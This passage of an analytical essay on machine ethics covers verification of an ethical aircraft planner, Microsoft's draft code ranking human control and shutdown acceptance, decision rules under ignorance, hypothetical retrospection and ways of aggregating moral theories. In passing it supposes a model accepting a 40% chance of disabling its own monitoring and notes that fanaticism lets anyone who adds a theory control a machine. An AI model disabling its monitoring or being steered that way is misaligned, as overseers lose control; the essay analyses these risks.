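The researchers used model checking to examine every combination of available sites and proved that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is not available. In other checks, they varied which duties each plan violated and whether the plans succeeded. The road and the power lines rank equally because choosing either violates the same duty.

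The proof shows that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If its camera fails to detect people in a field, the aircraft may land on them and the proof would still hold. The proof also does not test whether the ranking is right. It would hold for an aircraft that ranked property above people, as long as the aircraft chose the best plan by that ranking. Such an aircraft would also pass the check about the road, because the empty field violates no duty and is best under any ranking.

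A better check of the ranking would test that the aircraft never lands among people when the road is available. Someone has to decide that this is right before writing the check. Dennis and Fisher therefore separate checking that a program follows its rules from using particular scenarios to check that the rules are right. *MoralityGym*, a set of tests by Rosen, Singh and colleagues, also uses ordered duties and prohibitions, so it raises the same question of who chose the order.

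### Microsoft's draft code

Companies now write ranked priorities for much more general systems. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

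This order settles conflicts between human control and finishing a task, but not conflicts between the people in control. Suppose one manager tells a model to stop a payroll run and another, with equal authority, tells it to continue. The model needs a further rule, such as stopping whenever anyone with authority asks it to. Preventing harm to other people is also not among the four ranked items. If someone shuts down a model while it is adjusting a patient's drip, stopping takes priority under this order, even if stopping halfway is more dangerous than finishing.

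It is also unclear how a strict ranking should treat violations that are only probable. In Dennis's example, any risk of hitting people counts as a violation, however small. A model that treated risks to human control this way could do very little, since almost any action has a tiny chance of weakening that control. By contrast, an action violates Hooker and Kim's autonomy test only if the agent could not rationally deny that the action interferes with someone's plans. A model that applied this standard to human control might accept a 40% chance of disabling its own monitoring.

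A rule that forbids any action with more than a 1% chance of a violation can still allow a high risk over a whole task. If a model took 100 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%. A limit on the total risk of the task would prevent this, but a planner that maximizes task performance might then use up the entire allowance, as the self-driving cars did.

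## How should an agent choose when outcomes are uncertain?

An agent can keep to a limit on risk only if it knows how likely each harm is. Often it doesn't know, and a limit doesn't determine which of the remaining options it should choose. In the 1950s, mathematicians and economists studied choice without probabilities as a "game against nature", in which the agent picks an act, nature picks a state of the world, and the two together determine the outcome.

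### Four rules that need no probabilities

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) uses axioms to compare rules for such games. His standard example has four acts and four states. Suppose a rescue boat has four search plans, and the result depends on which of four currents has carried off a life raft. The numbers under the currents show how many people the boat rescues.

| Plan | Current 1 | Current 2 | Current 3 | Current 4 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
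|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Four well-known rules recommend four different plans:

- **Laplace's rule** treats the states as equally likely and picks the highest average, which is plan A.
- **Wald's rule**, also called maximin, picks the best worst case, which is plan B.
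- **Hurwicz's rule** gives a weight α, the degree of optimism, to a plan's best case and 1 − α to its worst. Plan C scores 4α and plan B scores 1, so C wins if α is above one quarter.
- **Savage's rule** looks at regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result any plan would have had in the same state. In current 2, for example, B rescues one person when C would have rescued four, so its regret is 3. The rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is plan D.

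TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends Wald's rule for people in charge of health or safety, and Savage's for elected politicians who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. This bases the choice of rule on who is deciding, but the people affected, such as those on the raft, have the same interest in being rescued whoever decides.

### Why no rule meets every axiom

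Milnor's main axioms are requirements on how a rule ranks the acts:

| Axiom | Requirement | Rules that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive | None |
| Symmetry | The order in which we list acts and states makes no difference | None |
| Strong domination | An act that is better in every state ranks higher | None |
| Linearity | Adding a constant to every number, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, makes no difference | None |
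| Row adjunction | A new act does not change the ranking of the old ones | Savage |
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to every number in one state makes no difference | Wald, Hurwicz |
| Column duplication | Splitting a state into two identical states makes no difference | Laplace |
| Convexity | If two acts rank equally, a random mixture of them is at least as good | Hurwicz |

*Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives a short proof that explains most of the difficulty. Here, (2, 1) denotes a plan that rescues two people in one state and one person in the other.

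1. By symmetry, (2, 1) and (1, 2) rank equally.
2. Split the second state in two. By column duplication, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2) rank equally.
3. By symmetry again, (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) rank equally.
4. By transitivity, (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) rank equally. Row adjunction allows us to combine the comparisons, because it keeps each one fixed when all three plans are available.

But (2, 2, 1) never rescues fewer people than (2, 1, 1), and rescues more in one state. Gustafsson concludes that no rule can meet these axioms and also favor a plan that is sometimes better than another and never worse.

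Milnor's strong domination is weaker, since it applies only when a plan is better in every state, but it is enough when combined with column linearity. If we subtract 2, 1 and 1 from the three states in step 4, then (0, 0, 0) ranks equally with (0, 1, 0), so one extra rescue in a single state makes no difference. By symmetry, this holds for every state. Column linearity lets us add the rescues one state at a time, so (0, 0, 0) ranks equally with (1, 1, 1), which strong domination forbids.

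Giving up column linearity avoids the contradiction but has a serious drawback. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) proves a version of a theorem by Hurwicz: if a rule is transitive, respects a weak form of dominance and is unaffected by reordering or splitting states, it can depend only on the best and worst cases. With 100 possible currents, such a rule would rank a plan that rescues four people in 99 of them and nobody in the last equally with one that rescues four in a single current and nobody in the rest.

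Another way out is to weaken transitivity, so that an agent can be indifferent between acts A and B, and between B and C, without being indifferent between A and C. Congar and Maniquet find in *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance* that only three rules then satisfy duplication, a strong dominance axiom and some further conditions. One rule is cautious, another is its adventurous mirror image, and the third strictly prefers one act to another only if both of the others do.

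### Which axioms are moral requirements?

Somebody has to give up an axiom, so it matters which of them have moral force and which only make a rule tidy.

There is a good moral case for column duplication, the axiom that splitting a state into two identical ones should not change which act is preferred. Gustafsson compares an act worth 8 in one state and 2 in another with an act worth 1 and 7. Laplace's rule prefers the first act, by an average of 5 to 4. If we split the second state in two, the averages become 4 and 5 and the preference reverses. It would be hard to justify to a drowning person's family that a rescue boat went elsewhere because a programmer had listed "strong wind" as two kinds of weather. TU Delft gives the axiom no importance for its own field and mistakenly lists it among those that every rule obeys, although Laplace's rule violates it.

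Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule depends on how we list the states, so the complaint is not specific to Laplace's rule. We need a list that isn't arbitrary. One proposal is to treat two states as different only if some possible act would turn out differently in them. Gustafsson expects this to produce a huge number of states, which would be a serious problem for a machine that has to go through them.

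The case for column linearity depends on what the numbers mean. Suppose a helicopter will rescue one person in current 3, whatever the boat does. Plan A's worst case rises from 0 to 1, so under Wald's rule it now ties with plan B, which ranked higher before. The boat makes the same difference as before, so anyone who judges a plan by the difference it makes should keep the axiom. Someone who thinks it especially terrible if nobody survives might reject it, but they could also put that judgment into the numbers by scoring "nobody survives" lower than a simple count of people would. The helicopter would then no longer add the same amount to every plan, so the axiom would allow the ranking to change.

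Row adjunction looks weaker as a moral requirement, since Kamm's case gave a reason a further option might matter. In the boat example, Savage's rule prefers D to A when all four plans are available. If we remove C, the best possible result in current 2 falls from four rescues to three, so A's largest regret falls to 1 and A ties with D. This change could be defended on the ground that people have a complaint against A only if another available plan would have saved them, but that complaint relies on hindsight, since the crew did not know which current had taken the raft. It therefore seems a poor reason to prefer one search plan to another.

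Wald's maximin rule meets most of the axioms but still leads to bad choices. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a bet in which you lose a penny if a bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green ink, and win a million pounds otherwise. Under maximin, you should reject the bet. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) discusses the related objection that the rule focuses on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. If there is a fifth current in which nobody can be saved, all four search plans have the same worst case, and the rule no longer gives the crew any reason to choose between them.

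### The rules inside a moral machine

The five principles that Limarga and colleagues formalised assume that the agent knows how each plan will end. For the AI 2023 conference, they adapted four strategies from game theory to three existing approaches to machine ethics in which the agent reasons about what it knows. They evaluated the results using the game-theoretic axioms and found that a strategy can be volatile in one situation and more robust in others. Zhong and colleagues describe each adapted strategy as a way to calculate a plan's goodness.

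The axioms help explain why no strategy is robust everywhere. Laplace's rule is stable when the planner finds new plans but not when it distinguishes more states, while Savage's rule has the opposite strengths. A designer who expects the list of plans to change during operation has a reason to avoid Savage's rule.

The choice of strategy for handling uncertainty can also make a principle lose properties. Utilitarianism met the Arrow choice condition because each plan's goodness was fixed. If goodness means low regret, a plan's goodness depends on which other plans are available. Removing plan C changes A from forbidden to permitted, which violates the condition because D, the only plan permitted before, is still available.

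### Maximising expected value

An agent that has probabilities can evaluate each option by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Choosing the option with the highest total is the most common approach in machine ethics when outcomes are uncertain. It takes every outcome into account, not just the extremes, and the choice doesn't depend on how finely we divide the states, because the probabilities divide with them.

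Expected value is also a standard based on what the agent could know. *Ethical Choice under Uncertainty* rejects the view that an agent acts ethically if its actions happen to turn out well, since the right choice would then depend on random events that have not yet occurred. A machine that makes the same kind of choice thousands of times has a further reason to maximise expected value, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. This reason is weaker if many machines run the same software, since a wrong probability will then skew all their choices in the same direction.

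Theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later by Leonard Savage, show that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it maximises expected utility. The theorems don't show that anyone ought to have such preferences, so a designer who relies on these results still has to defend their axioms.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that we often cannot put outcomes on a single scale. A holiday in Hawaii is worth more than an apple, but it is not worth a definite number of apples, and 1,001 apples are hardly more tempting than 1,000. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, add familiar complaints that consequentialism neglects commitments to friends and family, favours majorities over minorities, and asks too much of people.

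Expected value also leaves out who bears the risk. Suppose a delivery robot can save a minute for each of a thousand customers by cutting across a playground, with a small chance of injuring a child. If the total saving is large enough, the shortcut has the higher expected value. But the children bear all the danger for the customers' benefit, and nobody has asked them or their parents. The same danger would be easier to justify if it fell on the customers, who could choose slower delivery.

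Fairness can matter even when the number of people helped is certain. Ann and Bob both need the last dose of a drug. The agent can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it, and either way one person is saved. Suppose that treating Ann rather than Bob would also save a nurse a few minutes. If we add up the benefits within each state first, giving the dose to Ann is at least as good however the coin falls, and better if it falls for Bob. If we work out each person's chances first, we see that the coin toss gives Bob a 50% chance of living and the other policy gives him none. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, study which of two components to combine first, for example risk or time. Plain expected value gives the same total in either order, so it cannot reflect what many people find unfair about passing over Bob.

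A defender of expected value can add "Bob never had a chance" to the description of the outcome and score it as a loss. That works, but the designer would have to say in advance which features of an outcome count, as with the dinner guest's apple.

When a duty comes with a limit on risk, Kolker and colleagues point out that raising the limit for larger benefits could soon turn the duty into an elaborate form of utilitarianism.

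### Hypothetical retrospection

Hansson proposes *hypothetical retrospection*. The agent imagines looking back on its choice from the end of each plausible course of events, and asks whether the choice was defensible given what it knew at the time. It looks for an option it could defend from every endpoint.

Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you get nothing, but you can still defend the choice because you had a good chance of something much better. If you take the apple, you can't explain why you passed up that chance. So you should toss the coin. Hansson uses the term *negative retrospection* for the judgment that the decision itself was at fault, and avoids "regret" because people often regret things they could not have known.

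Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program. Each possible course of events after an action is a *branch*, and each branch supplies an argument that the action was acceptable. A branch of a different action attacks this argument if two things are true:

- it turned out better, for example because it brought more utility or broke no rule; and
- its action was also the better bet beforehand.

The program picks the action with the highest acceptability, which is 1 minus the total probability of the action's attacked branches. It also accepts verbal estimates of probability, such as "probable" for 63% to 87%.

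The program was tested on a university library system. A student is revising the night before an exam, and the system could recommend a book that all the other students have borrowed. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but it would use the other students' data without their consent, and there is a 5% chance that they would find out.

| What counts | Expected value of recommending | Expected value of not recommending | Program's choice |
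|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing, +1; others finding out, −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |
| Passing, +1; a ban on misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | Don't recommend |

In the first three tests, the program chose the action with the higher expected value, as it must when there is only one scale of utility. That action can be defended against every attack on the grounds that it had the highest expected value. Any other action with a lower expected value has at least one branch that turns out worse than some branch of the best action, and it can't be defended against the attack on that branch. With a single scale, hypothetical retrospection therefore always selects the action with the highest expected value, though it explains the choice differently.

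The answer can differ when there are several scales or several theories. The program allows ranked classes of utility, so a holiday can be worth immeasurably more than an apple. This answers Hansson's objection, but the program would then choose a one-in-a-billion chance of the holiday over a certain apple. If a designer ranked deaths above pain in the same way, a hospital robot would leave any number of patients in pain to avoid the slightest increase in the risk of a death.

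### The lost insulin

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* extends the method from single actions to policies, which also cover later decisions. This matters for the diabetic who has lost his insulin, because the value of waiting depends on what he does afterwards. If a death is scored at −10, stealing the neighbour's insulin has an expected value of −5 and waiting two hours has −8.4. If at most one person can die and nothing else counts, the chance of a death is 50% if he steals and 84% if he waits.

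We can put these figures into the 2023 program. Stealing has the better expected outcome, so its arguments survive every attack and its *non-acceptability*, the total probability of its attacked branches, is 0. Waiting scores 0.84 because the arguments for it fail in the branches that end in a death. Stealing has the lower score, so the agent should steal.

Adding a ban on stealing raises the non-acceptability of stealing from 0 to 1, because every branch in which the agent steals breaks the ban and no branch in which it waits does. Waiting stays at 0.84 if we count attacks as Kolker and colleagues do in their discussion of the library. In their printed algorithm, opposing attacks between the same two branches cancel out, and waiting would score 0. Either way, the agent now waits, although waiting makes a death much more likely.

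Non-acceptability cannot exceed 1, so the agent would still wait rather than steal if the chance of a death were 99%. It would also wait if the banned act were walking across the neighbour's lawn. Kolker and colleagues intend bans for things that no benefit can justify, and a modeller who uses them for ordinary rules will get absurd verdicts. The method is more reasonable about acts that carry only a risk of breaking a ban. If the agent had an option with a 10% chance of breaking the ban and otherwise the same prospects as stealing, that option's non-acceptability would be only 0.1, and the agent would choose it over waiting.

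None of these scores depends on who might die. The 50% risk of death from stealing could fall on the diabetic, who may be too ill for the insulin to help, or on the neighbour, who may need it herself. If it falls on the neighbour, stealing shifts the danger from the person who lost his insulin to someone who had no part in that loss. The expected value is −5 in both cases. A separate rule against putting bystanders at risk could distinguish them if the modeller records who might die.

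### What happens when we add copies

A score based on attacks might depend on how many options or theories are listed. In the 2023 program, copying a theory makes no difference because the program marks a branch as attacked only once, however many arguments attack it. Copying an option should make no difference either, but it does in the printed algorithm.

The algorithm lets one action attack another with the same expected utility, although the test as worded requires a higher one. Suppose the diabetic could steal the insulin by entering through the door or the window, with the same prospects. Because the algorithm allows these attacks, after a death he could always complain that the other way in might have gone better. The non-acceptability of stealing therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 for each way in. He would still steal, because the non-acceptability of waiting is 0.84.

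In other cases, adding a copy of a plan changes the program's choice. Suppose plan X has a 50% chance of killing one person and plan Y has a 40% chance of killing two. Their expected values are −5 and −8, and the program picks X. If there are two equivalent ways of carrying out X, each scores 0.5 while Y stays at 0.4, so the program picks Y, even though Y has 0.8 expected deaths and X has 0.5. This breaks row adjunction, and no moral reason seems to explain it. Requiring an attacker to have strictly higher expected utility than the plan it attacks would solve the problem.

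That repair would not be enough if the score added a branch's probability once for every argument against it, instead of once in total. With the ban in place, both outcomes of waiting attack both outcomes of stealing, so stealing would score 2 and waiting 0.84. Each further way of stealing would add another 0.84 to waiting's score. With three ways into the house, waiting would score 2.52 and the agent would steal. Entering the ban twice would raise stealing's score to 4 and make the agent wait again. An evaluator can catch such faults without settling any moral question, by copying each option and each theory in turn and checking that the agent's choice stays the same.

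## How should an agent choose when moral theories disagree?

Hypothetical retrospection lets an agent raise objections to an action from several moral theories, but the agent may think some of those theories much more likely to be true than others. Counting the theories for and against an action ignores this difference. In a case that Rautenbach and Keet describe, a railway company's software can switch a runaway train towards one worker to save five people. Utilitarianism favours switching, and so does egoism, because one death would bring the company less bad publicity than five. Kantianism and divine command theory forbid it. The count is two against two, and a designer could break the tie just by listing a second version of one of these theories.

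The usual alternative is to give each theory a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, with the credences adding up to 1. Many theories also determine how strongly they support each option. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls this strength of support the option's *choiceworthiness* and discusses several ways to combine it with credences.

### One case, six rules

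Suppose a care robot that has promised to keep its owner's secrets finds out that the owner has stopped taking heart tablets. It can tell the doctor, keep urging the owner to take the tablets, or say nothing. Its designer has some credence in each of three simple moral theories. Only the owner's health matters on the first, only freedom from interference on the second, and only the promise, which urging does not break, on the third.

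| Theory | Credence | Tell | Urge | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 40% | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Freedom | 35% | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Promise | 25% | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Let cᵢ be the agent's credence in theory *i*, and wᵢ(a) the choiceworthiness of option *a* under that theory. Each rule selects the option with the highest number in its row.

| Rule | Quantity to maximise | Tell | Urge | Say nothing | Choice |
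|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest theory | wₖ(a), where *k* has the highest credence | 20 | 8 | 0 | Tell |
| Likeliest permitted option | Total credence in theories that permit *a* | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.60 | Say nothing |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Σ cᵢwᵢ(a) | 8 | 5.95 | 4.5 | Tell |
| Borda | Σ cᵢbᵢ(a) | −0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Urge |
| Variance normalisation | Σ cᵢ(wᵢ(a) − μᵢ)/σᵢ | −0.26 | 0.11 | 0.15 | Say nothing |
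| Nash bargaining | Π (wᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^cᵢ | 0 | 5.71 | 0 | Urge |

In the Borda row, bᵢ(a) is the number of options that theory *i* ranks below *a*, minus the number it ranks above *a*. In the next row, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the theory's scores. In the last row, dᵢ is the score the theory would get if bargaining broke down, which I take to be its worst score.

Following the likeliest theory is simple, but the result depends on how the designer divides up the theories. Suppose the health theory has two versions, each with 20% credence, that agree about this case. The freedom theory is then the likeliest, so the robot says nothing. The other five rules give the same answer as before, because the credences of the two versions add up.

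Gustafsson and Olle Torpman suggest treating two theories as one if the agent is certain that they will never disagree in practice. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of someone who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The versions disagree only in rare cases, but that is enough to stop them from being treated as one theory. This person would therefore have to follow utilitarianism even when the act is wrong according to every version of prioritarianism, which together have 98% of the credence.

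Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem but ignores how wrong an option might be. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is unsure whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is permissible if it doesn't and extremely wrong if it does, option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. They think Susan should choose B, even though she is certain it is wrong.

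This example shows that their rules are not permissibility functions. They call the best option under moral uncertainty "appropriate" and leave aside how to combine verdicts about what is permitted. A designer who adopts one of these rules can say that the robot made a sensible choice given its credences, but not that the choice was morally permitted.

### Theories without a common scale

Maximising expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues defend this by pointing out that expected value also works for necessary truths. For example, someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7.

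But the bet pays in dollars whatever the digit is, whereas moral theories may have no shared unit. If we halve the health theory's scores to 10, 4 and 0, the expected choiceworthiness is 4 for telling, 4.35 for urging and 4.5 for saying nothing, so the robot says nothing. Yet the halved scores express the same theory, because halving changes neither the ranking of the options nor the ratios of the gaps between scores.

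A shared unit can be hard to find even for similar theories. Suppose utilitarianism adds up people's years of life, and a form of prioritarianism adds up the square root of each person's years. A drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. If each has lived 16 years, treating one of them is worth 9 utilitarian units and √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian unit. If each has lived 64 years, treating one is still worth 9 utilitarian units but only about 0.54 prioritarian units. In both cases, the theories agree that treating both people is twice as good as treating one. If we use this agreement to set an exchange rate, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

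Some moral theories may only rank options. According to MacAskill and colleagues, murder is worse than lying on Kant's view, and lying is worse than failing to help someone, but the question of which gap is larger has no answer. They recommend the Borda rule for such theories, partly because becoming more confident in a theory should never make the choice worse by that theory's standards. Rules based on majority contests between pairs of options can violate this. In their example of a military commander, raising the credence in one theory from 1/16 to 1/4 changes the choice from plan D to plan B, even though that theory ranks D above B.

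Adding an option can also change which of the existing options the Borda rule selects. Suppose the robot could also throw the unused tablets away. The health theory ranks this option last, the freedom theory ranks it between saying nothing and urging, and the promise theory ranks it equal to both. The Borda scores become 0.90 for saying nothing and 0.30 for urging, so the robot now says nothing instead of urging. No theory ranks throwing the tablets away above saying nothing, so it is hard to see why the extra option should matter. This change violates the Chernoff condition, which MacAskill and colleagues call contraction consistency, and they acknowledge the violation as an objection.

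When the gaps between each theory's scores are meaningful but the theories share no unit, the Borda rule ignores the size of those gaps. Ted Lockhart proposed stretching each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same best and worst scores. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, arguing that this gives equally likely theories "equal say". Under both methods, the robot should say nothing.

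Equal say is easier to justify for people than for theories, because a voter can complain about having less influence than a neighbour, while a theory is owed nothing. If the credences come from a survey, equal say might be a way of being fair to the people surveyed. Otherwise, the better argument for equal say is that an arbitrary choice of unit should not decide what the robot does, but that supports Lockhart's method as much as variance normalisation. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined, even on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is.

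### Bargains and parliaments

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation. It uses the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies together each theory's gain over the outcome without agreement, raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, and picks the option with the highest product. The theories don't need a common scale, because doubling one theory's scores multiplies every option's product by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

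In the example, bargaining selects urging because each of the other options gives some theory its worst score. It would still select urging if the robot could choose by lottery, because the best lottery between telling and saying nothing has a product of 5.35, compared with 5.71 for urging. Maximising expected choiceworthiness selects urging only if the health theory's score for telling is between about 10.9 and 11.5, with its other scores scaled in proportion. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) make the general criticism that this method tends to select extreme options and rarely selects a compromise.

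The bargaining result depends heavily on what happens if there is no deal. Because no real negotiation takes place, there is no fact about this, and the designer has to choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention one possibility, a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in that theory. If the promise theory's share goes to saying nothing, the lottery gives telling a 40% chance and saying nothing 60%. The expected scores are then 8 for health, 6 for freedom and 2.4 for the promise. Urging scores only 5 for freedom, below the lottery's 6, so it is no longer an acceptable deal. No other option or lottery improves any theory's score without lowering another's, so the robot would have to draw lots.

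Newberry and Ord develop Nick Bostrom's idea of a *moral parliament*, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives large groups of delegates a reason to compromise with small ones. The option with the most votes actually wins, so that the agent does not do something almost every delegate opposes.

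Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. She would choose pork pie if she followed the theory she finds most likely, and linguine with clams if she chose the option most likely to be permitted. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose lentil curry, since no delegate would object to it strongly.

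The robot's parliament would find it harder to agree. The 25 promise delegates do not care whether the robot urges or says nothing. If they vote for saying nothing, it wins by 60 votes to 40. If they vote for urging, telling wins with 40 votes, the result they like least. They have no reason to prevent this, because they think telling has a 40% chance however they vote. The delegates may propose new options, but in practice the designer would have to think of them.

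Bargaining also depends on how many decisions the agent considers together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. According to total utilitarianism, killing is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing the risk of extinction is much better than helping homeless people. According to common-sense morality, killing is much worse, and helping homeless people is slightly better.

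If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each, which has an expected score of 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both decisions together, she should let the two die and give the money to reducing the risk of extinction, which scores 9 on both theories. A robot that makes thousands of decisions a day could score much higher on both theories by bundling them, but bundling everything is impractical. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether or not the decisions are bundled, as long as each theory's total score is the sum of its scores for the two decisions.

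Some people like bargaining because it can justify splitting a charitable budget between causes. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But if each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its preferred cause receives, Nash's solution rates splitting the budget and giving all of it to one cause by a weighted coin toss as equally good. Most people who want to split their donations would probably be unhappy with the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the published paper (2024), they call this an open question.

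### When a tiny credence decides

Expected choiceworthiness has another problem, usually called *fanaticism*. Suppose the designer gives the care robot a fourth theory, with a credence of 0.1%. On this theory, interfering with someone's chosen path is a catastrophe, so telling and urging each score −10,000 and saying nothing scores 0. The other credences shrink slightly so that the total stays at 100%.

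| | Tell | Urge | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness before | 8.00 | 5.95 | 4.50 |
| After adding the fourth theory | −2.01 | −4.06 | 4.50 |

The robot now says nothing, previously the worst option, although the designer is 99.9% sure the new theory is false. Lowering the credence in that theory to one in a million does not change the choice if the catastrophe scores −10 million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of someone who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes her life to relieving their suffering. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, over a billion for each person, so even a very small credence that they are sentient can dominate her decisions.

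Variance normalisation largely avoids the problem because it shrinks the fourth theory's huge scores to the same spread as the other theories' scores. Bargaining avoids most of it, but only if lotteries over the options are allowed, in which case the solution gives urging a probability of about 97%. Without lotteries, every option gives at least one theory its worst score, so all the products are zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining can still be fanatical for some choices of the disagreement point.

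An agent may sometimes be right to act on an unlikely theory with high stakes. Someone almost certain of consequentialism might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because they think there is a small chance that killing is seriously wrong. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless, overly timid or intransitive. But fanaticism, or letting unlikely theories with high enough stakes decide, is also a security problem for a machine, because anyone who can add a theory to its list can control it. An evaluator can test for fanaticism by adding a theory with a tiny credence and raising its stakes to see whether the agent's choice changes.

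### Tests in reinforcement learning

Philosophers usually discuss a single choice between complete options. A learning agent takes many small steps, and each step affects which choices it will face later. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built the first agents of this kind that act on several moral theories at once. The agents move around a small grid in four versions of the trolley problem:

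- In the classic version, the agent can switch the trolley from a track with X people to a track with one.
- In the double version, the side track has two people, and the agent can instead push a large man in front of the trolley.
- In the guard version, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man.
- In the doomsday version, the agent can also trigger an event that harms a very large number of people.

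The agent has some credence in a utilitarian theory that counts all harms and some in a deontological theory that counts only harms the agent causes. The guard version shows why small steps matter, because lying is worthwhile under the utilitarian theory only if the agent goes on to push the man, and its credence in the deontological theory may keep it from doing so. It is therefore too optimistic to estimate an action's value under each theory by assuming that the agent will follow that theory later.

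Ecoffet and Lehman first had their agent maximise expected choiceworthiness. Its behaviour changed greatly when they scored the deontological wrong of switching as −10 instead of −1, though both numbers expressed the same theory. They then tried two methods that do not depend on the scale. In *Nash voting*, a separate program for each theory has a limited voting budget and learns how to vote for or against each move, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. *Variance voting*, which involves no tactics, divides each theory's estimates of future choiceworthiness by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets, then adds the results, weighted by credence.

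One of the four properties sought is the *Pareto condition*, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the agent does not choose the lower one.

| Property | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto condition | Probably fails, but no proof | Proved |
| An extra action that is never chosen makes no difference | Passed the doomsday test | Failed the doomsday test |
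| Higher stakes for a theory give it more influence | Failed with one trolley, partly passed with two in a row | Passed |
| The agent can choose a compromise | Failed, except when trained against unknown opponents | Passed |

With a single trolley, a program in Nash voting gains nothing by saving any of its budget, so the theory with more credence wins however many people are on the track. With two trolleys in a row, the programs learn to save votes for the case with more at stake. In the double version, the agent can push, switch or do nothing, and switching is the compromise. Switching scores −2 on utilitarianism, compared with −1 for pushing, and −1 on deontology, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Nash voting never chose to switch, except for minor artefacts, because each program put all its votes on its favourite option. MacAskill and colleagues had dismissed tactical voting as irrelevant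 to moral uncertainty because theories cannot lie about their rankings, but Nash voting reintroduces the problem by training programs to vote tactically.

The doomsday test shows how an action that no theory supports can change the result of variance voting. Doomsday scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. We can estimate its effect by treating the case as one decision, with X equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. The agent switches to save ten people if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 37% when doomsday is not an option, or about 78% when it is. The threshold rises because doomsday greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the difference between ten deaths and one counts for much less.

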